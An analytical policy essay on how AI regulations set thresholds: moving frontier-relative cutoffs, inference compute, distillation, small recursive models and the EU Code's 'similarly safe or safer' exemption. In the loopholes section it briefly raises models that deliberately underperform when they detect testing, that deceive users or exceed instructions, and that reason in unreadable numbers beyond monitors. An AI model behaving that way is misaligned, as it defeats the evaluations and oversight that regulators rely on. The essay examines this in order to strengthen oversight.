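Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 led the index with 150 when it came out in August 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Like the hypothetical Heron, GPT-5 could fall 17 points behind without changing.

On the strict reading of Article 3(64), GPT-5 stopped counting as having high-impact capabilities on the day another model overtook it, although it would still be presumed to have them because of its training compute. A rule covering models within ten points of the leader would have stopped covering it in about April 2026, if the lead rose steadily. The definitions with a time lag cover it for longer. If a better model came into wide use in November 2025, GPT-5 would leave the Forum's class in November 2026.

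Oddly, the Forum's wording can also exclude a new model while still counting an older one with identical abilities as a frontier model. On this index, GPT-5 still counted at the start of September 2026, because no other model of that age could beat it. By then it had been in wide use for more than a year. If another company had released an exact equal of GPT-5 that month, the new model would not have counted, because it would not have outperformed GPT-5.

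One way to keep models from dropping out of coverage is to classify them once, when they are new. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period, and any model trained during that period is covered if it is at least a tenth as large. If the duties then apply permanently, GPT-5 remains covered however many rivals overtake it. But later models of equal ability still aren't covered, and they will far outnumber the original ones.

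### Why the gap grows fifteenfold a year

An example with training compute shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a threshold is always set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. The largest run now uses 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^25, and a dangerous ability needs exactly that much. Suppose also that the largest run grows fivefold a year, the top of the four-to-fivefold range that Kumar and Manning cite, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the ability to a third each year.

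After one year, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and the ability needs 3.3 × 10^24, a 15-fold gap. After two years, the threshold is 2.5 × 10^26 and the ability needs 1.1 × 10^24, a 225-fold gap. If the threshold had stayed fixed at 10^25, the gap after two years would be only nine-fold, because only the amount the ability needs would have changed.

Models in the gap matter because more people can afford them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who weigh the value of an AI ability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors steadily gain a reason to acquire the ability, and the gap between what they want and what a control regime will tolerate widens. A threshold tied to the frontier stops covering an ability at about the point where this demand starts to grow quickly.

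That can be harmless when defenders also use the newest models. If banks scan their own software with the best model available, a criminal with a two-year-old model may find only holes that the banks have already closed. In that case, how far the criminal's model is behind the frontier is a fair measure of the danger. It is much harder to see how this would work for a biological weapon, since the release of a better language model doesn't make people less vulnerable to a pathogen. Kumar and Manning leave open the choice between fixed and moving thresholds, which they think depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the amount relative to the frontier.

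### One company can move everyone's threshold

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run depends on a single model. Suppose ten companies each have a model trained with between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so that all ten are covered. If one of them then trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the other nine companies are no longer covered, even if the new model performs poorly. Something like this happened in 2020, when GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the year's training compute on Epoch AI's list and only seven models came within a factor of ten of the largest run. A year later, 19 models did. A regulator could make such jumps rarer by basing the threshold on the third-largest run or on an average of the top five.

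That would require figures from five companies, though, and even one company's figure is hard to get. The compute figures on Epoch AI's list are estimates, and leading developers rarely publish their own. With a fixed threshold, a company needs to know only how much compute it has used itself, but with a moving one it also needs to know how much its most secretive competitor has used, ideally before it commits to a training run that may last for months. The regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the threshold, but anyone could multiply that by ten to work out the size of the leader's run.

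Benchmark scores are easier for outsiders to obtain, at least for released models, but they are available only after training. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability, but they accept that cruder measures are often easier to administer and more predictable for the companies being regulated. They give this as one reason why laws tend to use compute, revenue or spending.

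### The American export rule

The United States briefly had a rule whose threshold moved with rivals' public releases. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Besides controls on chips, it introduced controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The weight controls began at 10^26 operations, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. They didn't apply to open-weight models or, the firm reported, to closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even above 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that the threshold would rise automatically as open-weight models advanced,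 and that no existing model reached it at the time.

Such an exemption makes sense because a foreign government gains little by obtaining a closed model if it can download a better one for free. Companies use the same logic when they measure a model's added risk against what competitors already offer. But every advance in open models then loosens the controls on closed ones, even if the open model comes from a country that the controls were meant to hold back. Since nobody can recall published weights, the threshold could hardly ever fall once it had risen.

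How easily someone could exploit this depends on what is being compared, which two law firms reported differently. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a comparison of the number of training operations, which allows the scale to "float upwards" with published models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe a comparison of how powerful the models are. Suppose the model that counts as the most advanced open one took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A more powerful closed model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 operations would then be exempt on the first account but controlled on the second.

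The rule also rewarded openness directly. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, warned that countries facing restrictions might turn to open-source development as an "escape hatch", because the controls on the weights of a model trained on American-controlled hardware no longer applied once its developer published them. The strength of that incentive was never tested. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it.

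### Why regulators might still want one

Despite these defects, a moving threshold still focuses inspections on the models where new dangers usually appear first. According to Brundage and colleagues, these models are also the least well understood, other things being equal, and the lessons of studying them should also apply to weaker systems. Findings from auditing this year's leading system can inform the tests and safeguards for systems that reach the same abilities later.

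Regulators also have limited staff. The chairs of the EU Code wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. That would be about two people for each of the 48 or so new models that may cross 10^25 in 2028, or between six and seven for each of 15 models near the frontier. Governments can't easily hire more, because there are probably a few hundred specialists in independent frontier safety evaluation in total, according to Brundage and colleagues. Two people could check a company's paperwork, but they would be unlikely to find an ability that nobody had thought to test for.

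This is persuasive as a way of deciding where inspectors should spend their time, but much less so as a reason to release older or cheaper models from their safeguards, because a danger remains after inspectors find it. If they find in 2027 that a leading model can guide a novice through making a weapon, then under a threshold that follows the frontier they will move on to the next leading model in 2028. To keep acting on the 2027 finding, the regulator has to set a fixed requirement for any model with that ability, however far behind the leaders it has fallen.

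## Where classes based on design misjudge new systems

Grouping AI systems by how developers built them helps a regulator only if systems built in similar ways have similar capabilities. They may not if a system uses extra computation after training, has an unusual architecture, or is trained on another model's answers or on data from a narrow field. Any of these can leave a capable system below a threshold, and some models above a threshold are no more dangerous than those below it.

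### The same model with more computation

Compute thresholds ignore inference compute, though it can raise the score of a model whose parameters never change. The simplest way to use more of it is to make many attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, and something can recognise a correct answer, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

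If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts matter more for cyberattacks than for making a pathogen, because an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, while checking each attempt at a pathogen takes laboratory work.

Extra computation can also go into checking each step of a long task, where a modest gain in reliability per step can look like a new ability. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the chance of completing a task of r steps as q^r, where q is the model's probability of getting each step right. For a task of 20 steps, raising q from 90% to 97% lifts the chance of success from 12% to 54%.

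Some of the clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. In each puzzle, the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with six samples per puzzle and 88% with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computation. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimated the cost per puzzle at $200 with six samples and $20,000 with 1,024.

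The company Poetiq got a larger gain at a much lower price by building software around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Such software generates candidate solutions, tests them on the puzzle's worked examples and uses the errors to improve them. According to ARC Prize (2025), Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 a puzzle, and Poetiq's system scored 54% at $31. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Poetiq reported 75%, above the human average of 60%, and said the model had received no special training. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* also records an objection that the method is specific to these puzzles and may not transfer to real work.

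The objection has some merit. ARC Prize finds that such software currently works only in the field it was built for, and only if the underlying model already has knowledge of that field. It also suspects that ARC puzzles were well represented in Gemini 3's training data, because the model used the benchmark's colour code without being given it. The scores therefore show that a company can greatly improve a model's performance on a chosen task without training it, but not that any model can become generally more capable by running for longer. The EU's one-third rule for modified models would not apply to such a company, because the rule counts only further training.

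Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a system in which six openly available models improve on one another's answers. Together they beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of which answers people are likely to prefer. The European Commission requires a developer that merges models to add up their training compute, but models that only exchange text remain separate, so the requirement probably doesn't apply to them.

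In September 2026, *Beyond Training* compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. In its example, an ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass but only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference at inference. These figures are illustrative, so they don't establish how much training a developer could actually save.

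The comparison leaves out American state laws, one of which came close to covering inference. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as the governor first signed it, required developers to test whether someone could run a model "with increased computational resources" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. The act still used training compute to determine which models needed the test. The version that replaced it in 2026 does not include this test in its list of what a developer's safety framework must cover.

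Adding inference compute to training compute would not solve the problem. ARC Prize counted 33.5 million tokens for 100 puzzles in the cheaper o3 test, so the expensive one probably used about 5.8 billion. Processing that many tokens in a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, would take about 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/7,000 of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Under a law that added the two figures, o3's two settings would have nearly the same total, even though the expensive one scored 12 percentage points higher.

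*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms instead, each with its own weight:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

With logarithms to base 10, a 172-fold increase in inference compute adds about 2.2 × b to the score, regardless of training compute. The paper calls this measure imperfect. The main difficulty for a regulator is that training compute is fixed for a given model, but each user decides how much inference to pay for. The regulator would have to assume an inference budget, and the developer of an open-weight model can't make users stay within it.

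Duties could instead fall on the companies that run models for customers. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but it depends on the company running the model to cooperate. None of the 20 is adequate against a hostile state that runs models itself.

### Learning from a larger model's answers

A compute threshold also rests on the assumption that a developer must use a lot of compute in its own training run to give a model an ability. Distillation avoids much of that compute by training a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions and trains the student to reproduce them. With full access to the teacher, the student can also learn the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carries more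 information than the chosen token alone.

DeepSeek measured the effect in its January 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. It fine-tuned an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems and R1 solved 79.8%. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of the same size, without R1's answers, and that model solved 47.0%.

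The transfer needed very little compute. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the student on them once would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Generating them with R1 would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or ten times that if DeepSeek threw away nine samples for each one it kept. Even then, the total would be below 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than an eighth of the European Commission's lowest fixed threshold for modified models.

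R1's own base model was already below the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, so this was not a case of avoiding the Act's rules. The test was also in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and a student model might learn less from its teacher in other fields. Still, the result shows how little of the teacher's training compute is needed to train a student.

Harned explains how a company could use distillation to avoid the EU threshold. The company would train a teacher model with more than 10^25 FLOP but never offer it in Europe, then use it to train a smaller student model below the threshold and sell only the student there. He adds that this might not work, because the Act also allows classification by benchmarks and other indicators. But the Commission would first have to notice the student. According to Ansari, no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check whether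 a developer has used distillation to get around a threshold.

An early text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The version signed in December 2025 covered a distilled model only if its compute cost was above $5 million and the model it was distilled from had taken more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The final version (New York State Senate, 2026) has no clause on distillation. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

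The final text counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". A student with its own parameters is hardly a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's compute apparently doesn't count towards the student's total. If a company distils its own frontier model, it remains a frontier developer because of the teacher, but it need not publish a transparency report for a student below 10^26. If another developer trains the student on the teacher's published answers, the law may not cover that developer. California probably has the same gap, since Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that both states use the same compute threshold.

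The clause that New York dropped would have missed many student models anyway. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the clause's $5 million threshold corresponds to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 2,000 times what DeepSeek's distillation would have needed on the estimate above. The clause also defined distillation as producing a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. To apply that definition, a regulator would have had to test and compare both models, which a compute threshold is supposed to make unnecessary.

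### A puzzle solver with seven million parameters

A new architecture could in principle become highly capable with too little compute to reach any threshold. The Tiny Recursive Model looked like a candidate when Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's research laboratory in Montreal published it in October 2025. It has seven million parameters in two layers, which it uses repeatedly. The model stores a draft answer and working notes as numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times and then revises the draft.

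Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, compares its results on ARC puzzles with those of far larger models.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not given | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 (thinking) | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Training for these puzzles took about three days on four H100 chips, or 288 chip-hours. At the rate in the European Commission's example for the same chip, that is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. This is 1/200 of the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and 1/20,000 of the threshold for systemic risk.

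The model can do very little besides solve puzzles, so its ARC scores don't measure general ability or show that a compute threshold failed badly here. It can't write or hold a conversation, and it gives a single fixed answer to each puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate versions for different kinds of puzzle. The design that did best on very hard Sudokus (87.4%) scored zero on mazes.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, independently tested the published version that ARC Prize uses for verification and found even narrower limits. During training, the model learns a separate code for each puzzle, which it receives along with the grids. When the testers replaced this code with a blank or random one but left the grids unchanged, the score fell from 40% to zero. They don't think the model had simply memorised the answers, but they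 question how easily anyone could use it on new tasks that don't already have a code.

They also found that part of the score came from inference compute. The model normally attempts 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids rotated, and takes a majority vote. With a single attempt, it scored 29.25%. The repeated revision that gives the model its name mattered less than one might expect, since accuracy with voting was already 38.25% after the first of four steps.

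The original scores also came from puzzles that anyone can download. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize uses less accessible puzzles for its official scores to reduce the risk that developers have trained on them. A related model with 27 million parameters scored 5.0% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison, but only 2.0% on the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The Tiny Recursive Model's public scores may also be too high.

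So the compute threshold gave the right result here, since the model poses no evident danger and needs no scrutiny. A capability rule that took a score of 40% on ARC-AGI-1 alone as a sign of advanced general ability would have done worse, because it would have covered this puzzle solver and left out Gemini 2.5 Pro. A regulator would need results from many different tasks before treating an unfamiliar system as generally capable.

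Other designs make training compute hard to define. CompressARC, which ARC Prize also describes, has only 76,000 parameters, and they are random until it is given a puzzle. It then trains on that one puzzle for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set this way. Its training compute is zero when a customer receives it. CompressARC doesn't need regulation, but a more capable system of this kind would do most of its learning after its developer had reported a compute figure.

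The type of arithmetic could matter too. Harned mentions an experimental language model of about three billion parameters that avoids matrix multiplication, which accounts for most training compute. New York counts "integer or floating-point operations", so it would cover training done in whole numbers. The EU counts only floating-point operations, so a strict reading might leave such training out. The problem is still remote, since nobody knew whether the design would work in much larger models.

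### Models that know one field

A specialised model only has to learn one subject, so it can become very good at it with comparatively little compute. This is the best argument for the revoked American order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. A model that helps researchers design a better enzyme might also help someone alter a virus, and its lack of general abilities doesn't reduce that potential harm.

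But nobody had shown that dangerous biological abilities appear at a thousandth of the compute needed for dangerous general ones, and Hooker's example of a protein model above the lower threshold gives some reason to doubt it. Training data is also only a rough guide to danger, because the same category includes models trained on harmless plant enzymes and models trained on human viruses. A separate threshold for each field is still better than one figure for everything, as long as experts in the field can say what they are worried about.

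Current laws, by contrast, mostly leave specialised models out. Under the EU's AI Act, only a general-purpose model can be classed as posing "systemic risk". The Commission excludes models built only to transcribe speech from the general-purpose category, and by the same reasoning it would exclude a model that can only design proteins. Other parts of the Act may apply to particular uses of such a model, but its developer would not have to look for systemic risks.

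New York's final law has the same limit. The New York State Senate's text requires a frontier model to be a "foundation model", one that its developer trained on a broad data set and designed for generality of output, and that users can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The law names expert-level help in creating a biological weapon among its catastrophic risks, but it would not cover a model trained only on biological data, which could provide some of that help. The version signed in December 2025 would have covered such a model if it exceeded the compute and cost thresholds, which applied to any AI model. The change has made little practical difference so far, because the protein model in Hooker's example used less than a hundredth of 10^26 operations.

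### Large runs with ordinary results

Requiring generality prevents some false alarms. A company might use a lot of compute to train a system that only transcribes speech, and there is no reason to check whether that system could help with weapons. But the requirement doesn't prevent false alarms about general models that are merely inefficient, such as Falcon 180B, which took about five times as much compute to train as a better model with eight billion parameters.

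A developer can also have a sound commercial reason to use more training compute than it needs. It can often match a large model's quality with a smaller one by training the smaller one for longer. The training costs more, but each token that the model later produces costs less. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* gives the number of tokens after which the extra training has paid for itself:

Q* = extra training compute / compute saved per token

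Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, performs exactly as well as one with 50 billion parameters, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At two operations per parameter, the smaller model uses 10^11 fewer operations for every token. After 40 trillion tokens, that saving equals the extra 4 × 10^24 operations used to train it. A company that expects a popular chatbot to produce more tokens than that should choose the smaller model. It would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although it is no more capable than the larger model, which is below the threshold.

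This error usually does less harm than missing a dangerous model. But it burdens developers that have done nothing risky, and it gives a company a small reason to prefer the design that costs more to run.

### Avoidance and efficient engineering

Almost every technique that can keep a system below a threshold is also a normal engineering practice. *Beyond Training* lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using more inference than would otherwise be economical. A company that gave no thought to regulation might use any of the first three to save money, and might use distillation to make a product that is cheaper to run.

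The fourth is better evidence of a developer's motives. If a company expects to produce far more than Q* tokens, training for longer is cheaper. A company that instead trains less and relies on expensive inference is spending more than it needs to, so it must have another reason. It may lack the chips for a longer run, or it may want to release the model quickly. But if the run stops just short of 10^25 while the model is still improving at a reasonable cost, the company may plausibly be avoiding the threshold. Keeping biological sequences at 49% of the training data, to escape the American order's lower threshold, would be similarly hard to explain on technical grounds.

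A company's intent matters when a regulator decides whether to punish it, but much less when the regulator decides whether a model needs safeguards. Two models with the same abilities are equally useful to an attacker, even if only one developer was trying to avoid the rules. A ban on deliberate avoidance would therefore leave most of the gap open. A definition based on performance, like the one Brundage and colleagues propose for audits, would cover a capable system whatever its developer intended.

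### Whether the strongest models still need the most compute

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the strongest general-purpose models have so far all taken a great deal of compute to train. Most of the exceptions above fit that claim. Poetiq got its results from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and its software would have achieved little with a model that lacked the relevant knowledge. DeepSeek's student model needed a much larger teacher. The Tiny Recursive Model didn't rely on a larger model, but it can't do general work, and Grok 4 beat it even on ARC puzzles.

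Results on ARC-AGI-2 were similar at the end of 2025. The winning entry in ARC Prize's contest, which rewards low-cost, open solutions, scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a general model from one of the largest developers, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. The two scores come from different sets of hidden puzzles, so the gap is only approximate.

For 2026 models, the claim is plausible but hard to check. GPT-6 Astra, which led Epoch AI's index in September, comes from a company with access to enormous compute, and no small developer has overtaken it on that index. But outsiders can only estimate its training compute, and they can't easily tell how much of a new model's advantage comes from a larger training run and how much from longer reasoning when it answers. *Beyond Training* says that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. That is right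 if "determine" means that nothing else matters, but a threshold for choosing which models to inspect needs only a reasonably strong correlation between the two.

Even if the claim is true, it applies only to the leading models. An ability that first appears above the threshold may later appear below it, since a company can distil it into a smaller model or reproduce it by running a weaker model for longer.

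## Exemptions for models judged as safe as an earlier model

AI companies usually release a large model alongside smaller, cheaper versions, and updates follow within months. If evaluators had to repeat all the tests for every version, they would spend much of their time confirming that the smaller models are less capable than the large one. Some rules therefore let a developer compare a new model with a particular earlier one, the reference model, and skip part of the assessment if the new model is no more dangerous.

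This kind of threshold is relative to an earlier model, not to the frontier. A new model can qualify whether it matches the most capable models or is years behind them, as long as it is as safe as the earlier one. The result can be no more reliable than the original judgement about the earlier model, and it also depends on how closely two models must match to count as equally safe.

### What can serve as a reference in the EU

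The EU's Code of Practice includes such a rule in Appendix 2 of its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The appendix treats each systemic risk separately, so a model can be a "safe reference model" for cyberattacks without being one for biological weapons.

A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 is eligible to be the reference model without further assessment. A later model must have gone through the Code's full process of identifying, analysing and reducing risks. Its developer must have judged the remaining risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, must have received the report.

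The company making the comparison must also know enough about the reference's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Under the Code, a company counts as knowing enough about its own models, and about any other model if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters. A competitor's closed model will therefore rarely qualify. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

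### Three conditions for the new model

The Code calls a model that passes the comparison "similarly safe or safer". The developer first works out how the new model could contribute to the harm in question. The model fails if the developer foresees any scenario that differs materially from those for the reference model. A model that can operate a web browser might fail this step if its reference model could only write text.

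The second condition is that the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of both general ability and abilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The third condition is that there is no known difference in abilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reason to think the risk has risen.

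The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The Code gives no figure, but one can be estimated statistically. If two models each score about 60% on a benchmark of 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points from chance alone. If these errors are independent, the new model would have to score about 8 points below the reference model for the developer to be 95% confident that it was no better. With 2,000 tasks, 2.5 points would be enough. A small benchmark therefore requires a wide margin, which is hard to reconcile with the Code's permission to ignore minor increases.

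Under the final wording, none of the conditions requires the new model to be derived from the reference model, so a company could train a model from scratch and still claim the status. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the Code's term in its template for company safety policies (METR, 2025). An earlier METR template used "safely derived models", which suggested a small model made from a large one.

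### What the developer may skip

The exemption mostly removes outside scrutiny. For a risk on which the new model is similarly safe or safer, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release. After release, it doesn't have to give them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model is similarly safe or safer on every identified risk, the developer can also stop sending the AI Office an updated report every six months (a duty that applies only to its most capable models) and doesn't have to publish a summary of the report.

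Under the Code, the developer must still carry out its own evaluations, report serious incidents and, before release, send the AI Office a report justifying how both models meet the criteria. It must update that report if something undermines the case for the model's safety. But the duties the exemption removes are the ones that would let outsiders discover that the comparison was wrong.

A separate provision exempts a model from the Code's security duties if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Like the similar exemption in the American export rule, this one doesn't require the downloadable model to be safe.

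### A large model and two siblings

Suppose a company puts a large model called Osprey through the full process and releases it. Two months later it releases Osprey Mini, a smaller general model, and Osprey Code, which it trained further on programming. All three have the same tools and safeguards.

| Model | General score | Cyberattack score | Biology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey | 80 | 64 | 55 |
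| Osprey Mini | 66 | 49 | 41 |
| Osprey Code | 72 | 71 | 40 |

Osprey Mini scores well below Osprey on everything. If the developer finds no new scenario and no worrying change in behaviour, it can skip outside evaluation of Osprey Mini for both biology and cyberattacks. Osprey Code is exempt for biology but needs outside evaluation for cyberattacks, because it scores 7 points higher there than its reference model.

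Half a year later, researchers find prompts that draw far more help with pathogens out of Osprey than the original tests did, so Osprey loses its status as a safe reference for biology. The company then has six months either to find another suitable reference for the siblings or to complete the work it skipped.

Six months is generous, since the Code elsewhere treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. But the company still can't ignore a danger it knows about, because a separate commitment allows it to keep a model on the market only while it judges the risks acceptable. A technique that works on Osprey may well work on related models with similar training, so the company should try it on them within days.

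### Loopholes in the comparison

The exception for older models is the most obvious weakness. The Code's chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of advanced models on the European market when the Code appeared. Any of them could serve as a reference for its own developer without having gone through the Code's process. If one has a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for in 2025, a new model could have the same ability and still qualify for the exemption.

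This loophole matters less for frontier models as they improve. GPT-5 came out a month after the Code and so doesn't benefit from the exception, and a model that clearly outscores o3 can't use o3 as its reference. But the exception has no end date, so companies can keep using it for cheaper models that only match the best models of mid-2025.

Light benchmarks also measure a model's capabilities much better than its tendencies. Two models could have identical scores even though one is more willing to deceive its user or exceed its instructions. The third condition covers such tendencies, but its first part applies only to "known" differences, and a developer that runs few behavioural tests will know of few. A model might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which would make it look safer than its reference model. The Code requires evaluation methods that minimise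 this risk, but nobody can yet be sure that these methods work.

The list of differences in the third condition leaves out how the company releases the model. Suppose the reference model is available only through the company's own interface, and the new model has equal scores but open weights. A careful reader of the Code would reject this comparison, either because users could remove the new model's safeguards, which creates a new scenario, or because there are "other reasonable grounds" to expect more risk. It would be better to include the release method in the list.

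A lower price can also make a weaker model more useful to an attacker. Suppose that a large model succeeds in 10% of attempted break-ins and costs $20 per attempt, while a smaller version succeeds in 2% and costs $1. With $20, the attacker gets one attempt with the large model or 20 with the small one. If the attempts are independent, the small model has a 33% chance of at least one success. A benchmark that allows one attempt per task would rank the small model as safer. The Code tells evaluators to match the methods of likely attackers, so they should compare the models at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of attempts.

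### How small increases add up

Disregarding minor increases can let them add up. If model B scores no higher than A, and C no higher than B, then C scores no higher than A. But if B scores about the same as A, and C about the same as B, C may still score well above A. If a regulator ignores increases of up to m points and lets each accepted model become the next reference, the score can rise by n × m points over n steps. With a tolerance of 2 points, it can rise by 10 points in five steps.

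| Model | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fully assessed) | 60 | – | – |
| B | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 64 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 66 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 68 | 2 | 8 |
| F | 70 | 2 | 10 |

The danger a model poses can grow faster than its test score. A model that is 90% reliable at each step completes a 20-step attack in 12% of attempts. At 91% reliability, it succeeds in 15%, a change that a developer might call minor. After five one-point increases, the model is 95% reliable at each step and succeeds in 36% of attempts, about three times the original rate.

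The Code limits this by requiring a reference model to have completed the full assessment, unless it predates the Code. A similarly safe or safer model has skipped part of that assessment, and the six-month rule describes these "exempted and/or reduced parts" as work still to be completed. This most naturally means that such a model can't be a reference itself. In the table, C would then have to be compared with A, not B, and a gap of 4 points is harder to dismiss. A company might argue that B did complete the process, with the reductions the Code allows, so it would help if the AI Office explicitly ruled out that interpretation.

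If the company gives C a full assessment and finds its risks acceptable, C becomes a legitimate reference and scores can keep rising from there. This is reasonable because the company has examined C's risk directly rather than inferring it from B's resemblance to A.

Anthropic's safety policy once used the same safeguard with a much wider tolerance. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment of any model with at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model that had one. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The policy also required an assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

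Suppose Anthropic had assessed one model and then released three more without assessing them, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before. The three would have had 1.8, 3.2 and 5.8 times the effective compute of the assessed model. The third would have needed an assessment, because the policy's fourfold threshold was relative to the last model assessed, not to the previous release.

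Even so, a model can change a lot before its effective compute grows fourfold. If training compute grows fourfold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and quadruples in just under seven months. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which describe the risks of its models, and dropped the fourfold trigger. The company no longer relies on an estimate of effective compute that outsiders could hardly check, but it probably has more discretion over which changes require a new assessment.

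### Why a new design should fail

A benchmark tests only a small sample of what a model might do. When two models have similar designs and training, it is reasonable to assume they also behave similarly on tasks outside the sample. A truly new design removes the basis for that assumption, even if the model's scores are low.

Appendix 2 doesn't list architecture among the differences that count, so a company could try to get an exemption for an unfamiliar system based on its scores. The required safety margin should prevent this, because the uncertainty about a system nobody has studied is larger than any realistic gap in scores.

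The third condition will also exclude some new designs more directly. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can monitor this text for signs that a user is planning an attack. If a new model reasons in numbers that people can't read, as the Tiny Recursive Model does with its notes, this monitoring no longer works, and the new model has weaker safeguards than its reference. A system that learns after release, like a more capable CompressARC, would fail because its scores on release day would soon be out of date.

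A strict exemption based on resemblance gives companies some reason to keep building designs that regulators already know. A new architecture might be safer than the old one, but its developer would have to pay for a full assessment that a competitor with a familiar design could partly avoid.

### California's exemption before training

Earlier versions of SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, had a looser exemption. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes two mechanisms for aiming the bill at models that could cause massive harm. The first was a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which also covered models expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024 would have. The second exempted models above the threshold that lacked hazardous capabilities.

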